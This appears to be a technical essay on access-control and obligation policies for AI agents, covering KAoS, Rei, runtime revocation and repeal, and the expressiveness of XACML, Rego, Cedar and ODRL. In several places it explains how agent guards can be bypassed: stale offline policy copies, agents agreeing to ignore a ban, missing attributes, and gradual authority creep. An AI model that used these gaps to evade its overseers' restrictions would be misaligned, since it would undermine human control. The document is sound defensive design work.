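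Suppose the small firm now has four agents, for post, travel, invoices and the calendar. P1 permits each of them to email files, share links or upload files, and to do so with the clerk, the owner, the accountant, the bank or a supplier. That makes 4 × 3 × 5 = 60 permitted cases. P2, which ranks higher, forbids the post and travel agents to upload files to the bank or the supplier. That makes 2 × 1 × 2 = 4 forbidden cases, all of them within P1. Harmonization replaces P1 with three permissions:

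| New permission | Agents | Actions | Destinations | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | invoices, calendar | all three | all five | 2 × 3 × 5 = 30 |
| 2 | post, travel | email, share links | all five | 2 × 2 × 5 = 20 |
| 3 | post, travel | upload | clerk, owner, accountant | 2 × 1 × 3 = 6 |

Together they cover 30 + 20 + 6 = 56 cases, which is the original 60 less the four forbidden ones.

The order of the dimensions changes which new policies KAoS creates, but not what they permit together. If KAoS started with destinations, then agents, then actions, it would produce permissions for 36, 12 and 8 cases, which again total 56. If P2 covered everything in P1, harmonization would leave no permission.

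The result is exact, but it replaces the administrator's one permission with three, and a later ban may split some of those again. The formula also requires the choice in each dimension to be independent of the others. It doesn't fit a permission for employees to use their own department's printers, because the permitted printers depend on the employee.

### Ranking policies without rewriting them

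By 2008, KAoS had stopped trimming policies whose ranks differ. It leaves both as written, and the guard applies the higher-ranking one when an agent acts. In the example above, P1 would keep its 60 cases and P2 would block four of them. If somebody deleted P2, those four cases would be permitted again without anyone having to restore them to P1. The drawback is that P1 alone no longer shows what the agents may do.

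If a new policy conflicts with an existing one of equal rank, KAoS rejects the new policy and recommends ways to remove the conflict. A waiver therefore takes effect only if it ranks higher than the obligation it limits. KAoS rejects a waiver of equal rank. It accepts a lower-ranked waiver, but the obligation overrides it.

Numeric priorities made these checks fast, because KAoS had to test a new policy only against others with the same number. But Uszok and colleagues found that people had trouble choosing meaningful numbers and keeping track of how they related to each other. For example, an administrator who gives a ban a priority of 50 has to know that no routine permission has a priority of 60. A number also doesn't show why someone chose it, so a later administrator can't easily tell whether the ranking is still right.

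Policies can also be ranked by the person or role that issued them, when they were created, the scope of their subject or action, their modality, or a named level such as "high" or "low". A user can move a policy up or down the list by hand.

These rules can produce different winners. Here is how some of them would settle the conflict between the owner's ban in January and the office manager's permission in June:

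| Precedence rule | Winner |
|---|---|
| The owner's policies outrank the manager's | ban |
| Newer policies outrank older ones | permission |
| Policies for one agent outrank policies for all agents | permission |
| Policies for the whole firm outrank policies for part of it | ban |
| Policies on a narrower class of action outrank policies on a broader one | neither |
| Prohibitions outrank permissions | ban |

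The rule about narrower actions can't resolve this conflict because neither class of actions contains the other. The ban covers customer records sent to any outsider, while the permission covers any file sent to one outsider. Ranking policies by scope can also put either the broader or the narrower policy first. In examples from Uszok and colleagues, policies for a larger domain outrank those for a domain inside it, but policies for one model of robot outrank those for robots in general.

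### Rules about rules

Rei instead lets its users write *meta-policies*, which are policies for interpreting other policies and settling conflicts between them. In *A Policy Language for a Pervasive Computing Environment*, Kagal, Finin and Joshi allow contradictory rules to stay in the system. When two of these rules apply to the same request, the engine looks for a suitable meta-policy.

A meta-policy can rank two named rules. If rule A1 gives Mark the right to print and rule B1 prohibits it, `overrides(A1, B1)` lets him print. A meta-policy can also favour one modality over another. Under negative precedence, prohibitions outrank rights and dispensations outrank obligations. Positive precedence reverses both. A policy author can set the precedence for certain actions, certain agents or a whole policy. By default, the engine checks for a setting for the action, then one for the agent, and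 then the policy-wide one.

AgenticRei uses a named priority in an example about exporting data. Joshi and colleagues combine three rules:

- **Prohibition:** no agent may export a regulated dataset.
- **Permission:** an agent may export a regulated dataset if it presents a credential issued by the compliance authority named in the policy.
- **Meta-policy:** this permission outranks this prohibition.

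Anything without a permission is forbidden by default. The printed rules therefore give these results:

| Dataset | Credential | Rules that apply | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulated | none | prohibition | refused |
| Regulated | from another issuer | prohibition | refused |
| Regulated | from the named authority | prohibition and permission | allowed |
| Unregulated | from the named authority | none | refused by default |

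The last row looks odd because an approved agent may export sensitive data but not ordinary data. A real organisation would presumably have another policy that permits ordinary exports. The permission is also broader than its description, because its condition checks who issued the credential but not what the credential is for. Unless other software checks the credential's purpose, an agent with a training certificate from the compliance authority could export any regulated dataset.

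Joshi and colleagues prefer a named priority to a numeric one or to the order in which software reads the rules. Anyone who reads the policy can see which exception overrides which ban, and the organisation can give a higher authority control over the priority.

But a priority between two named rules resolves conflicts only between those two. Suppose another rule lets project members export their own dataset. It conflicts with the organisation's prohibition, and the printed policy contains neither a priority between these two rules nor a general preference for permissions or prohibitions. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that Rei lacks tools to check policies for conflicts in advance, so a gap like this may go unnoticed until somebody asks to export the data.

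Kagal's *Rei Ontology Specifications, Ver 2.0* distinguishes priorities between rules in one policy from priorities between whole policies. If two conflicting rules belong to different policies, the policy writer has to rank the policies. AgenticRei's example avoids this by putting the prohibition and the exception in the same policy. If a project kept its exception in a separate policy, ranking that policy above the organisation's would let it override every organisation-wide ban it conflicts with, even though the project needed only one exception.

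Rei also has a setting for whether the engine checks priorities or modality first. If the organisation chose negative precedence and set the engine to check modality first, the ban on exports would always override the named exception.

### Should a prohibition always win?

A system can avoid most of this work by letting every prohibition override every permission. In April, Microsoft adopted a version of this rule for its agent governance toolkit, which lets developers attach policies to folders. Previously, a rule in a subfolder could replace a rule of the same name from the folder above, so a project's policy could turn a company-wide ban into a permission. Microsoft's *ADR 0014* (2026), a record of the design decision, makes the parent folder's bans immutable so that more specific policies cannot get round security restrictions set at a higher level.

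This also makes it easy to withdraw access. If an agent misbehaves, an administrator can add one ban and be sure it works, without searching for every permission that might override it. When administrators overlook a conflict, the system refuses the agent something it should have allowed, which usually does less damage than a leak of customer data.

Military security has long used a similar arrangement. Moffett and Sloman describe a US Department of Defense scheme that forbids everything by default. People can grant permissions that override this default at their discretion, but mandatory bans override those permissions.

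Real bans have exceptions. Joshi and colleagues mention an organisation that forbids data exports but must comply with a subpoena. If prohibitions always override permissions, no separate permission can let the agent comply, so someone has to edit the ban, which may be easy. The rule "No agent may export a regulated dataset without a credential from the compliance authority" allows and refuses the same exports of regulated data as AgenticRei's rules, without a meta-policy.

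Editing the ban works less well when several departments, such as legal, research and tax, need exceptions, because a mistake in one edit could weaken the ban for everyone. With named exceptions, the ban stays as it was, and an administrator can delete the research team's exception without touching the others. But nobody can tell how strict the ban is without also reading every rule that outranks it.

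A sensible arrangement is to let prohibitions win by default, so that conflicts nobody considered are resolved safely, and to allow named exceptions for conflicts somebody has considered. Whether this works depends on who may create exceptions, because a project team that can rank its own permission above the company's ban is not really subject to the ban.

*From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) describes looser methods used in other systems for language models. Some ask a language model to resolve the conflict, and others choose the policy whose text most resembles the user's request. According to the paper, choosing by resemblance brings chance into a decision that should be deterministic. A customer could get a different verdict by rewording the same request. The paper also reports that no current approach offers formal guarantees when the conflicting policies are enforced in different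 ways, for example when a content guideline for the model conflicts with a strict access rule.

### When a duty meets a ban

*Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026), a benchmark of how agents handle contradictory instructions, includes a case in which an agent receives an urgent request at 7 p.m. A user has told the agent never to email external clients after 5 p.m., but its customer-service procedure requires an immediate reply to urgent requests at any hour.

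If the prohibition takes precedence, the agent doesn't send the email. Moffett and Sloman consider this kind of conflict less serious than one between a permission and a prohibition, because the reference monitor blocks the action, so it's clear whether it happens. Kagal and colleagues reach a similar result in Rei. An agent with a duty to act also needs a right to do so, so the conflict reduces to one between a right and a prohibition.

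Both accounts settle only whether the agent may send the email. The agent still has a duty to reply to the client, who has heard nothing, so it will be in breach whatever it does. Moffett and Sloman warn that such a conflict may stop an organisation's work.

Negative precedence in Rei doesn't remove the duty either. It ranks dispensations above obligations, but a ban on sending an email is not a dispensation from replying. AOPL, another language for agent policies, lets policy writers rank one authorization against another or one obligation against another, but that doesn't help to rank a duty against a ban. *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance* (2025) traces such conflicts in AOPL to the lack of a clear relationship between permissions and obligations.

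In the 2003 version of KAoS, a higher-ranking ban would narrow the obligation so that the agent no longer had to email clients after 5 p.m. This would in effect waive the duty, although nobody had decided that urgent requests could wait. In the 2008 version, policies of different rank both stay in force, so the guard can block the email while the duty remains on the agent's list of obligations.

Even if the duty ranks above the ban, the agent may still be unable to reply. KAoS can narrow the ban to exclude the reply, but under a tyrannical default the agent also needs a permission to send it. Without one, it can't reply, just as the small firm's agent couldn't carry out its duty to warn the bank.

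Some policies only appear to conflict, because a duty usually requires just one suitable action, while a ban rules out every action of its kind. Suppose an agent must reply to a message but may not send email overnight. It can obey both policies by phoning, if the procedure accepts a call and the agent can make one, or by waiting until morning, if the reply isn't due until noon the next day. The agent cannot obey both only when the ban covers every way of performing the duty before the deadline.

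When that happens, the firm needs to decide what to do about the duty as well as the ban. It could waive the duty to reply immediately to requests that arrive after 5 p.m. and require a reply by 9:30 the next morning. If urgent requests can't wait, it could keep the ban on the agent, give the duty to reply to an on-call employee, and require the agent to alert that employee.

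## How are policies imposed, changed and removed while an agent is running?

If the firm hands urgent replies to an on-call employee, it has to change several policies at once, and it may do so while the agent is halfway through answering a client. Jung and colleagues write that policies should ideally be changeable at any time. But a change takes time to reach the software that enforces it, and some actions and duties will have begun under the old policies.

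### Imposed rules and agreed rules

An authority can impose or remove a policy without the agent's consent, but a policy that agents have accepted by agreement binds both sides.

Suppose the small firm and a supplier agree to share delivery data. The supplier's agent must report each dispatch within an hour, and the firm's agent must not pass the reports on to other suppliers. The firm's owner could easily delete that ban from the firm's own system, but this would break the agreement, because the supplier shared its data on the understanding that the ban would hold. To end an agreed policy properly, the owner must get the supplier's consent or follow the agreement's terms, such as giving a month's notice.

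Uszok and colleagues report that by 2008 the KAoS team was building a service that would let partner organisations negotiate policies. An agent that can make agreements can take on duties that its owner never considered, so the owner needs to impose a policy on which agreements the agent may accept. Permissions gained by agreement should also rank below the owner's bans, or two agents could escape a ban by agreeing to ignore it.

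### From the editor to the guards

In KAoS, an administrator starts a policy change in a graphical tool, either by writing a new policy from menus or by activating a dormant one. The administrator can attach a reason to the policy, which helps anyone later decide whether it is safe to delete.

KAoS then checks the policy for conflicts with the existing ones. In the 2004 version, if precedence didn't settle a conflict, the administrator could remove one of the policies, change the priorities or have KAoS narrow one automatically. The developers were also working on splitting a policy into the part that overlapped with the other policy and the part that didn't, so each could have its own priority.

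This check misses some harmful changes. Jung and colleagues describe one policy that stops a group's members from communicating with each other and another that stops them from communicating with outsiders. Both are prohibitions, so they don't conflict, but together they silence the whole group. A new ban can also prevent an agent from performing a duty it already has. The team hoped that KAoS would later flag both kinds of problem. Without such a tool, an administrator should review the pending duties before committing a ban.

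Once an administrator commits a policy, KAoS encodes it in OWL. In 2004, adding a policy usually took less than 340 milliseconds on a PC. The directory service then compiles the policy and sends it to the guards. It records what each guard has received, so it needs to send only the changes. When a guard reconnects, the directory service assembles the updates that the guard missed.

The directory also sends guards updates to the facts that policies depend on. For example, a guard holds a ready-made list of the agents in a group. If an agent leaves the system, the list becomes wrong even though the policies haven't changed, so the directory can send a new list.

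KAoS can treat a policy change as an action. Its ontology separates ordinary actions from "policy actions", which concern the workings of KAoS itself. In principle, an administrator can therefore use the usual KAoS sentence format to write a rule such as "The office manager is forbidden to delete policies issued by the owner."

### What an out-of-date copy permits

Because a guard without a connection keeps applying its saved policies, it can go on granting permissions that the administrator has withdrawn.

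Suppose the owner bans all payments at 2 p.m. after discovering a forged invoice, but the payments agent's guard is offline until 6 p.m. The agent may pay invoices of up to £500 and can pay ten an hour. The most it can pay out after the ban is

delay × rate × limit = 4 hours × 10 per hour × £500 = £20,000

The guard would permit all of these payments. If the owner can't shorten the delay, a lower limit or a cap on the number of payments per hour would still reduce the possible loss.

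The consequences of a delay depend on which change the guard has missed.

| Change the guard has missed | What happens meanwhile |
|---|---|
| New ban, or withdrawn permission | the agent can still do what it no longer may |
| Lifted ban, or new permission | the guard refuses actions that are now allowed |
| New obligation | the agent neglects a duty it hasn't heard of |
| New waiver | the agent does unnecessary work |

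A firm can limit the delay by giving saved copies an expiry time. For example, a guard that has had no contact with the directory for ten minutes could stop permitting payments. The agent then couldn't pay anyone during a long network failure, so the expiry time should depend on the action. A week might be fine for reading the office calendar. Uszok and colleagues had nearly finished another remedy, meant for mobile networks, in which guards pass policy updates directly to each other. A guard could then receive a ban from a neighbouring guard even if it couldn't reach the directory.

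Even when guards are online, they don't all update at the same instant. If the owner transfers the job of paying invoices from one agent to another, and each has its own guard, both agents may briefly be able to pay and might pay the same invoice twice. The owner can prevent this by withdrawing the first agent's permission, waiting for its guard to confirm the change, and only then granting permission to the second. Neither agent can pay during the switch, but this short delay is usually less harmful than a double payment.

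### Adjusting an agent's autonomy

People also change policies because they have learned more about what an agent can do. Jung and colleagues describe the aim of adjustable autonomy as a balance between the convenience of delegating everything and the comfort of keeping back any work that the system can't be trusted to do well.

Bradshaw, Feltovich and colleagues gave examples of these adjustments in their 2004 chapter. If a robot keeps relying on a sensor known to be faulty, people can reduce its permissions so that it stops attempting actions that will fail. They can also extend the permissions of an agent that can do more than it is allowed to. For example, a flying robot that patrols a space station for problems with the air might also carry a barcode reader that it doesn't use. The robot can take an inventory of equipment on its rounds if it is given permission to use the reader.

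Administrators can adjust duties as well. They can add duties to an agent that has time to spare, and waive or reassign the duties of one that has too many. Jung and colleagues point out that a positive obligation commits some of an agent's resources and so reduces what else it can do. They list four ways to help an agent whose achievable actions are too few:

- remove an obstacle in its surroundings
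- grant it more permissions
- give it outside help
- waive some of its duties.

For the small firm's agent, these might mean repairing the old ledger, permitting emails to the bank, finding a second signatory for large payments, or waiving a weekly report.

An agent's record is evidence only about the kind of work it has done. Paying 200 small invoices correctly is little evidence that an agent would notice a forged invoice for £40,000. The record may also stop being relevant if the firm replaces the language model behind the agent. The barcode reader was a comparatively safe extension, because a mistake in an inventory is usually easy to correct.

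KAoS left most of these decisions to people. In 2004 its developers were working on a formal model of when and how to change policies, and in 2008 they still listed automated adjustment as future work. *Runtime Revision of Sanctions in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz, 2020) describes software that automates part of this work for rules backed by penalties. The software learns from a running system how obeying or breaking each rule affects the system's goals. It uses this, along with an estimate of the agents' preferences, to revise the penalties. In a traffic simulator, it quickly found good revisions. A firm with one payments agent has far less data to learn from, and a serious mistake would cost it real money.

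Joshi and colleagues describe a newer framework, MI9, which authorizes agents continuously, looks for drift in their behavior and restricts them in stages. Some other systems let a language model update the policies during a task. A cautious small firm could let software tighten permissions automatically but require a person to loosen them. Automatic tightening still needs some care, because it can remove a permission the agent needs to meet a pending obligation.

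### An action already under way

Most enforcement points check a tool call before it starts. If the call uploads 3,000 files and takes an hour, the owner might withdraw the permission before the upload finishes.

Jaehong Park and Ravi Sandhu's usage control model, published in 2004, lets a system decide whether to allow an action before it starts and keep checking while it continues. If a required condition stops holding, the system can revoke access partway through. The action itself can change the facts the decision depends on. For example, a customer's prepaid balance falls as they use a service, and access ends when the balance reaches zero.

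Stopping an action isn't always the safest response. If an upload of 3,000 files stops after 1,200, the recipient still has those 1,200. If software stops a transfer after money has left one account but before it reaches another, the result may be worse than letting the transfer finish. The policy should therefore state, for each type of long action, whether the enforcement point lets it finish, stops it, or stops it and reverses the completed part.

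A new ban is easier to enforce partway through a long action if the action is split into short calls. If an agent pays 40 invoices through 40 separate calls, and a ban takes effect after the fifteenth, the enforcement point can block the other 25. If the agent submits all 40 in a single call, an ordinary enforcement point can't block the remaining payments once it has allowed the call.

Actions the agent has already scheduled are easy to overlook when imposing a ban. Suppose the agent asks the bank at 1:55 p.m. to pay an invoice the next morning, and a ban on payments takes effect at 2 p.m. The ban doesn't stop this payment because the agent doesn't need to make another call. The owner has to cancel it with the bank.

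### Repealing a policy

An agent may also still have duties under a policy after somebody repeals it. Suppose the agent must send the accounts clerk a record within five days of each payment. It makes a payment on 10 June, and the owner repeals the policy on 14 June. The kind of repeal determines whether the agent must still send the record.

Governatori and Rotolo's *Changing Legal Systems* takes from law a distinction between two ways of removing a rule. *Annulment* removes the rule and all its effects, including past ones. *Abrogation* removes the rule but generally leaves the effects it had before the repeal. If a policy has already obliged an agent to send a record, the agent still has to send it after the owner abrogates the policy, but not after the owner annuls it. The paper notes that lawyers disagree about the nature of abrogation and that practice differs between countries.

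To keep track of both kinds of repeal, software needs two dates. One is the time of the action, *t*. The other is the date of the version of the rules that somebody consults, *s*. If a rule took effect at time *a* and was repealed at time *r*, it was in force as follows:

| Version consulted | Times *t* at which the rule was in force |
|---|---|
| before the repeal (*s* < *r*) | *t* ≥ *a* |
| after abrogation (*s* ≥ *r*) | *a* ≤ *t* < *r* |
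| after annulment (*s* ≥ *r*) | none |

*Retroactive Legal Changes and Revision Theory* (Rotolo, 2010) describes two timelines, one within a given version of the legal system and one for how the system changes. The policy hash in AgenticRei's log can help explain why a payment went through on 10 June, but it doesn't show whether anyone has annulled the permission since.

Annulment is useful when a policy should never have existed. If an attacker adds a permission to pay a fake supplier, abrogating the permission stops further payments but leaves the earlier ones authorized. Annulling it makes those earlier payments unauthorized, although it doesn't bring the money back. The firm may also have to reconsider decisions that relied on those payments, such as raising the agent's limit after 50 payments without a complaint.

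It can be hard to decide how far such corrections should go. In an example from Governatori and Rotolo, a rule from 2006 classes people with an annual income below €5,000 as needy, and another gives needy people free council housing. In 2007, legislators repeal the first rule, lower the threshold to €3,000 and make needy people eligible for medical aid. If the repeal is an annulment, someone with an income of €4,000 loses the right to housing. If it is an abrogation, lawyers may argue that this person keeps the housing but no longer counts as needy, and so doesn't get the medical aid.

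Software can't annul a rule just by deleting the conclusions it led to. Suppose the small firm has these rules:

1. A registered supplier is an approved supplier.
2. The agent may pay approved suppliers.
3. The agent may pay registered suppliers.

If the firm annuls rule 1, a registered supplier is no longer approved, but the agent may still pay it under rule 3. Governatori and Rotolo use an abstract example of the same form to show that one method of deleting a rule's consequences would wrongly remove the permission to pay as well. Deleting only the supplier's approved status would be wrong if rule 3 didn't exist, because the permission to pay would remain with nothing to support it. To annul a rule correctly, software has to record which rules support each conclusion.

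In another of their examples, a rule requires people with a high income to pay the top rate of tax. If software deletes the fact that one taxpayer has a high income and then rebuilds the rules from the remaining conclusions, it produces a rule that everyone pays the top rate. In a second part of the work, Governatori and Rotolo (2008) added time to the logic to handle both kinds of repeal. Rotolo later found that, under some restrictions, revising the rules themselves can capture significant aspects of annulment and abrogation.

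### Permissions that come back

When the owner lifts a ban that outranked a permission, the permission applies again, as in KAoS. This is convenient if the ban lasts an afternoon, but after a year the permission may no longer be suitable. It might cover a supplier that the firm has stopped using, or an agent that now runs on a different model. The owner may not remember that the permission exists.

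KAoS also lets an administrator deactivate a policy, which then stays off until somebody activates it again. Similarly, under Britain's Interpretation Act 1978, repealing an Act that repealed an earlier one doesn't revive the earlier Act unless Parliament says so. A ban is best for a short emergency because it can stop many permissions at once. If the owner no longer wants the agent to have a particular permission, it is safer to deactivate or delete that permission as well.

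Deleting a permission doesn't necessarily stop the agent from taking the action, because another permission or a laissez-faire default may still allow it. The owner should test a sample action after the change to confirm that the guard blocks it.

### One permission from start to finish

The small firm has a tyrannical default, meaning the agent may do only what it is explicitly permitted to do. On 1 June, the owner permits the agent to pay invoices of up to £500 and requires it to send the clerk a record within five days of each payment. The agent has a separate permission to message the clerk.

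| Date | Event | May the agent pay? | Duty to send a record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 June | the owner commits both policies and the guard receives them | yes | none |
| 10 June | the agent pays an invoice for £320 | yes | due by 15 June |
| 11 June | the owner finds a forged invoice and issues a higher-ranking ban on payments | no | due by 15 June |
| 13 June | the owner lifts the ban | yes | due by 15 June |
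| 14 June | the owner abrogates both policies | no | due by 15 June |
| 15 June | the agent sends the record and the clerk's system confirms it | no | discharged |

If the owner had deleted the permission on 12 June, while the ban was in force, lifting the ban on 13 June would not have let the agent pay again.

The agent can fulfil its duty on 15 June only because it is still permitted to message the clerk. Before shutting an agent down, the owner should therefore let it finish its pending duties or give them to someone else.

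Annulling the permission would make the £320 payment unauthorized. The agent would still have to send the record, because the firm's obligation applies to every payment. If the duty were attached to the permission, as in AgenticRei, annulling the permission might also cancel the duty. The agent would then no longer have to send the record, even though the clerk would have more reason to want it.

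### Authority creep

The changes in the timeline were deliberate, but Joshi and colleagues are also concerned about changes that nobody properly decides on, which they call authority creep. In financial services, they write, firms introduce agents to support human decisions, then gradually relax the confirmation requirements and raise the limits on what the agents may do alone. The agent ends up with the powers of a high-risk system but only the oversight of a cautious pilot project.

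Responsibility can also be hard to trace. The product team owns the model, engineers own the infrastructure and the compliance team owns the policy, so no team can reconstruct who authorized a disputed action. Joshi and colleagues call authority creep and unclear accountability the dominant failures in practice, but they cite only one source for this and give no figures.

Joshi and colleagues report that the guidance on model risk that three US banking regulators issued in April 2026 excludes generative and agentic AI, but leaves each bank responsible for governing such systems.

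AgenticRei proposes making the limit itself a governed rule, as in the payments example. If the policy or a protected ontology contains the figure, nobody can raise it without authorization and a record. But authorized changes can still add up. If a manager raises a £500 limit by 20 percent every month, it reaches about £4,460 after a year, although no single increase looks large. The person who approves each increase should therefore see the total change since the last full review. The firm could also make increases expire after three months unless somebody renews them. Neither measure helps if the limit stays the same but the treasury officer starts approving every request without reading it.

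A larger organisation must also decide who may change which rules. Joshi and colleagues want a protocol for *delegated updates*, in which a lower authority can extend a higher authority's rules but not override them. They regard this as the structural fix for authority creep, because the protocol could require the higher authority to approve any increase in an agent's limit. In June 2026 they still described the protocol as an open problem. AgenticRei can already add a rule at runtime and update only the affected part of its stored conclusions, but it has no formal way to check whether the person adding the rule is entitled to do so.

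Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as an extension. Suppose the owner permits payments of up to £500 and the default forbids the rest. If the office manager permits payments of up to £800, this adds to the owner's permission but also overrides the limit that the owner intended. Let Perm(*P*) be the actions permitted under the owner's policies *P*, and let *U* be the manager's additions. A strict protocol would require

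Perm(*P* ∪ *U*) ⊆ Perm(*P*)

The manager could then restrict the agent further but never allow it anything new. A more flexible protocol would let the owner name a set of actions *D* that the manager may decide on:

Perm(*P* ∪ *U*) ⊆ Perm(*P*) ∪ *D*

If *D* contains payments of up to £1,000, the manager can raise the limit to £800 without asking the owner but needs the owner's approval to raise it to £2,000.

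These conditions cover only permissions. The protocol would also have to stop the manager from waiving the owner's obligations, or from editing the ontology so that a £2,000 payment no longer counts as a payment.

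## Can ordinary access-control languages express the same rules?

Many organisations already control access to files and web services with a policy language such as XACML, Rego or Cedar, and a firm that wants to attach a duty to a permission may not need a new one. Joshi and colleagues claim, however, that these three languages "address only the permit/prohibit subset" of what governing an agent requires. They call duties, principled conflict resolution, class-level rules and trust in named credential issuers "structurally inexpressible" in engines of this type. They report that design guidance from the Coalition for Secure AI recommends Cedar and OPA, the engine that runs Rego. If their claim is right, much current advice is inadequate.

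We can test much of the claim with one rule: an agent may install software on a managed computer but must notify the security officer afterward.

### XACML

XACML is a standard from OASIS, an industry body, and dates from 2003. An XACML rule has an effect, either Permit or Deny, and a condition on attributes of the subject, resource, action and surroundings. The last full standard, version 3.0, came out in 2013. OASIS's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 4.0* (2026), a draft from February, turns XACML into the XML form of a more general model. OASIS's *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (2026) defines that model, and OASIS's *JSON Representation of ACAL Version 1.0 (JACAL)* (2026) expresses it in JSON. The model is unfinished, and one section still has a note that it "needs a major rewrite".

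In outline, the installation rule looks like this:

```
<Policy PolicyId="install" CombiningAlgId="deny-overrides">
  <Rule Id="may-install" Effect="Permit">
    <Condition> action is install; host is managed </Condition>
  </Rule>
  <NoticeExpression Id="notify-security"
                    IsObligation="true" AppliesTo="Permit"/>
</Policy>
```

When the decision point permits an installation, it also returns a *notice*, which is either an obligation or advice. The enforcement point may ignore advice, but if the notice is an obligation, the enforcement point must block the installation unless it understands the obligation and "can and will" discharge it. For example, the agent can't install anything while the mail server is down. AgenticRei is less strict: it allows the installation and then passes the duty to the model as text.

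In an OASIS example of the same form, a physician may write to a patient's record provided that an email goes to the patient. Joshi and colleagues write that they know of no production engine that attaches a duty to a permission in this way. Later in the paper they acknowledge that XACML has obligations, but object that these are instructions to the enforcement point and have no life cycle. That objection is much fairer than the claim that XACML covers only permission and prohibition.

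An XACML obligation binds the enforcement point, not the agent. This works well when the duty is to send an automatic email. But if the duty is to write an assessment of the new software, no enforcement point can guarantee that a language model will do it. The policy author could instead require the enforcement point to record the duty and assign it to the agent, which ordinary code can do. The standard has no mechanism for tracking the duty after that.

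The draft also doesn't define any standard obligations. Policy writers and the developers of the enforcement point must agree on what `notify-security` means, including whether the message goes out before or after the installation. `IsObligation` defaults to false, so if a policy writer omits it, the instruction is only advice, which the enforcement point may ignore.

A waiver can go into the notice as a condition, such as "unless the computer is a test machine". The decision point then returns no obligation for test machines. But if an error prevents the decision point from evaluating the condition, the whole rule or policy becomes *Indeterminate*, and the agent may lose the permission as well as the duty.

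XACML can return Permit, Deny, *NotApplicable* (no rule applied) or Indeterminate (a failure). It therefore separates a missing permission from a failure, while AgenticRei returns DEFAULT-DENY for both. How an enforcement point handles NotApplicable or Indeterminate depends on its *bias*. A deny-biased one refuses unless it gets a Permit whose obligations it can discharge.

A permit bias is risky for agents. A Deny can also carry an obligation, such as alerting the security officer about a refused installation. Under the draft, a permit-biased enforcement point denies access only if it can discharge that obligation. Read literally, this rule means the installation could be approved if the mail server that sends the alert is broken.

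Missing attributes can also weaken a prohibition. By default, XACML treats a missing attribute as an empty collection, so a ban on sending files labelled "confidential" doesn't apply to a file with no label. The 2003 version of KAoS treated a missing value as matching any prohibition. An XACML author can get a similar effect by marking the attribute as required, which makes the result Indeterminate when the attribute is missing, and by using a deny-biased enforcement point.

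### Combining XACML rules

Each XACML policy names a *combining algorithm*, which turns the results of its rules into one decision:

- **deny-overrides:** a single Deny makes the result Deny.
- **permit-overrides:** a single Permit makes the result Permit.
- **first-applicable:** the first rule in the list that applies decides.

Users can also define their own combining algorithms. Joshi and colleagues object that these algorithms apply to a whole policy, whereas Rei can rank one named rule above another. But XACML policies can contain other policies, so an author can get the same effect by nesting. For example, AgenticRei bans exporting regulated data but makes an exception for agents with a compliance credential. An author can put just these two rules in an inner policy with permit-overrides, and put that policy inside an outer one with deny-overrides. The exception then overrides only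 this ban.

XACML can also express the credential test. A condition can specify the issuer of an attribute, so it can require an approval issued by the compliance authority. Joshi and colleagues claim that attribute-based rules can't do this without naming the issuer outside the policy, but in XACML the name is in the policy.

Nesting becomes awkward when exceptions overlap. If a legal exception should override two bans and a research exception only one of them, the policy writer may have to repeat a rule in several places, whereas in Rei they only have to add one more priority statement.

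Some algorithms can also drop duties. Suppose one rule lets the maintenance agent install anything, and another lets any agent install software if the security officer is notified. Under permit-overrides, the decision point may stop at the first rule and never reach the second. OASIS specifies that notices from unevaluated rules are not returned, so nobody would notify the officer. Where this variation is unacceptable, OASIS recommends a deterministic algorithm such as ordered-deny-overrides.

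### Rego

Rego is the language of Open Policy Agent (OPA), an open-source decision engine that reached version 1.0 in December 2024. Rego descends from Datalog, a language for querying facts with logical rules. A Rego policy takes a JSON document as input and can return any JSON document, not just yes or no.

```
default allow := false

allow if {
    input.action == "install"
    input.host.managed
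}

duties contains {"do": "notify", "who": "security",
                 "within_minutes": 60} if allow
```

For an installation on a managed computer, a program that queries both `allow` and `duties` receives `true` and a record of the duty, including its time limit. Returning the duty as data is an alternative to the separate rule that Joshi and colleagues say a Rego author has to write, which checks for an earlier event and must be chained by hand. The word `duties` has no special meaning in Rego, so the surrounding program has to read the list and act on it. If the programmer forgets to include this step, the agent installs the software without the officer being notified.

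Rego also has no built-in rule for conflicts between permissions and prohibitions. The policy author decides how they combine, for example by writing that an action is allowed if a permission applies and no prohibition does, unless a listed exception covers it. OPA reports an error if two rules assign different values to the same single-valued result, contrary to Joshi and colleagues' statement that it resolves conflicts by the order in which it loads policy files.

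### Cedar

Cedar, which Amazon Web Services released as open source in 2023, is deliberately smaller. Each policy begins with `permit` or `forbid`. Cedar denies any request without a matching `permit`, and any matching `forbid` overrides every `permit`, regardless of policy order.

```
@duty("notify-security")
permit (
    principal,
    action == Action::"install",
    resource in HostGroup::"managed"
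);
```

The first line is an annotation, which Cedar ignores when it makes a decision. But Cedar reports which policies determined its answer, so the surrounding program can look up their annotations and find the duty. Cedar can't check whether the duty makes sense, and another author can't waive it with a separate policy. To exempt test machines, the author would write one permission for test machines without the annotation and another for all other machines with it.

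Cedar handles classes better than Joshi and colleagues suggest. They write that a Cedar author who wants to protect health information must list every type of record or maintain a separate list. But a Cedar rule can cover a whole group in a hierarchy, which the program supplies as data. If a genetic test result belongs to the group of health records, and that group belongs to protected health information (PHI), a ban on reading anything `in` PHI covers the test result. A new type of record needs a new entry in the hierarchy but no change to the ban, just as in AgenticRei.

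Rego can follow a similar hierarchy through a built-in function. In XACML, the software that supplies a file's attributes can list every class the file belongs to, such as "genetic test result", "health record" and "PHI", so the policy only has to check for "PHI". An ontology could generate that list.

### ODRL

The Open Digital Rights Language (ODRL) began as a way to describe what people may do with digital content. Version 2.2 has been a recommendation of the web standards body W3C since 2018. It has permissions, prohibitions and duties, and its vocabulary already includes the two actions in the example:

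```
"permission": [{
  "target": "ex:office-software",
  "action": "install",
  "duty": [{
    "action": "inform",
    "informedParty": "ex:security-officer",
    "consequence": [{ "action": "uninstall" }]
  }]
}]
```

A *consequence* is a further duty that arises if the agent neglects the first. Here, an agent that fails to inform the officer must uninstall the software and still inform the officer. Unlike XACML and Cedar, ODRL can thus state a contrary-to-duty obligation directly.

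The word "then" is harder to express. ODRL treats a duty on a permission as a precondition, so on a strict reading the agent has to inform the officer before it installs anything. To require the notice afterwards, the policy writer has to add a separate obligation with a constraint that ties it to the installation.

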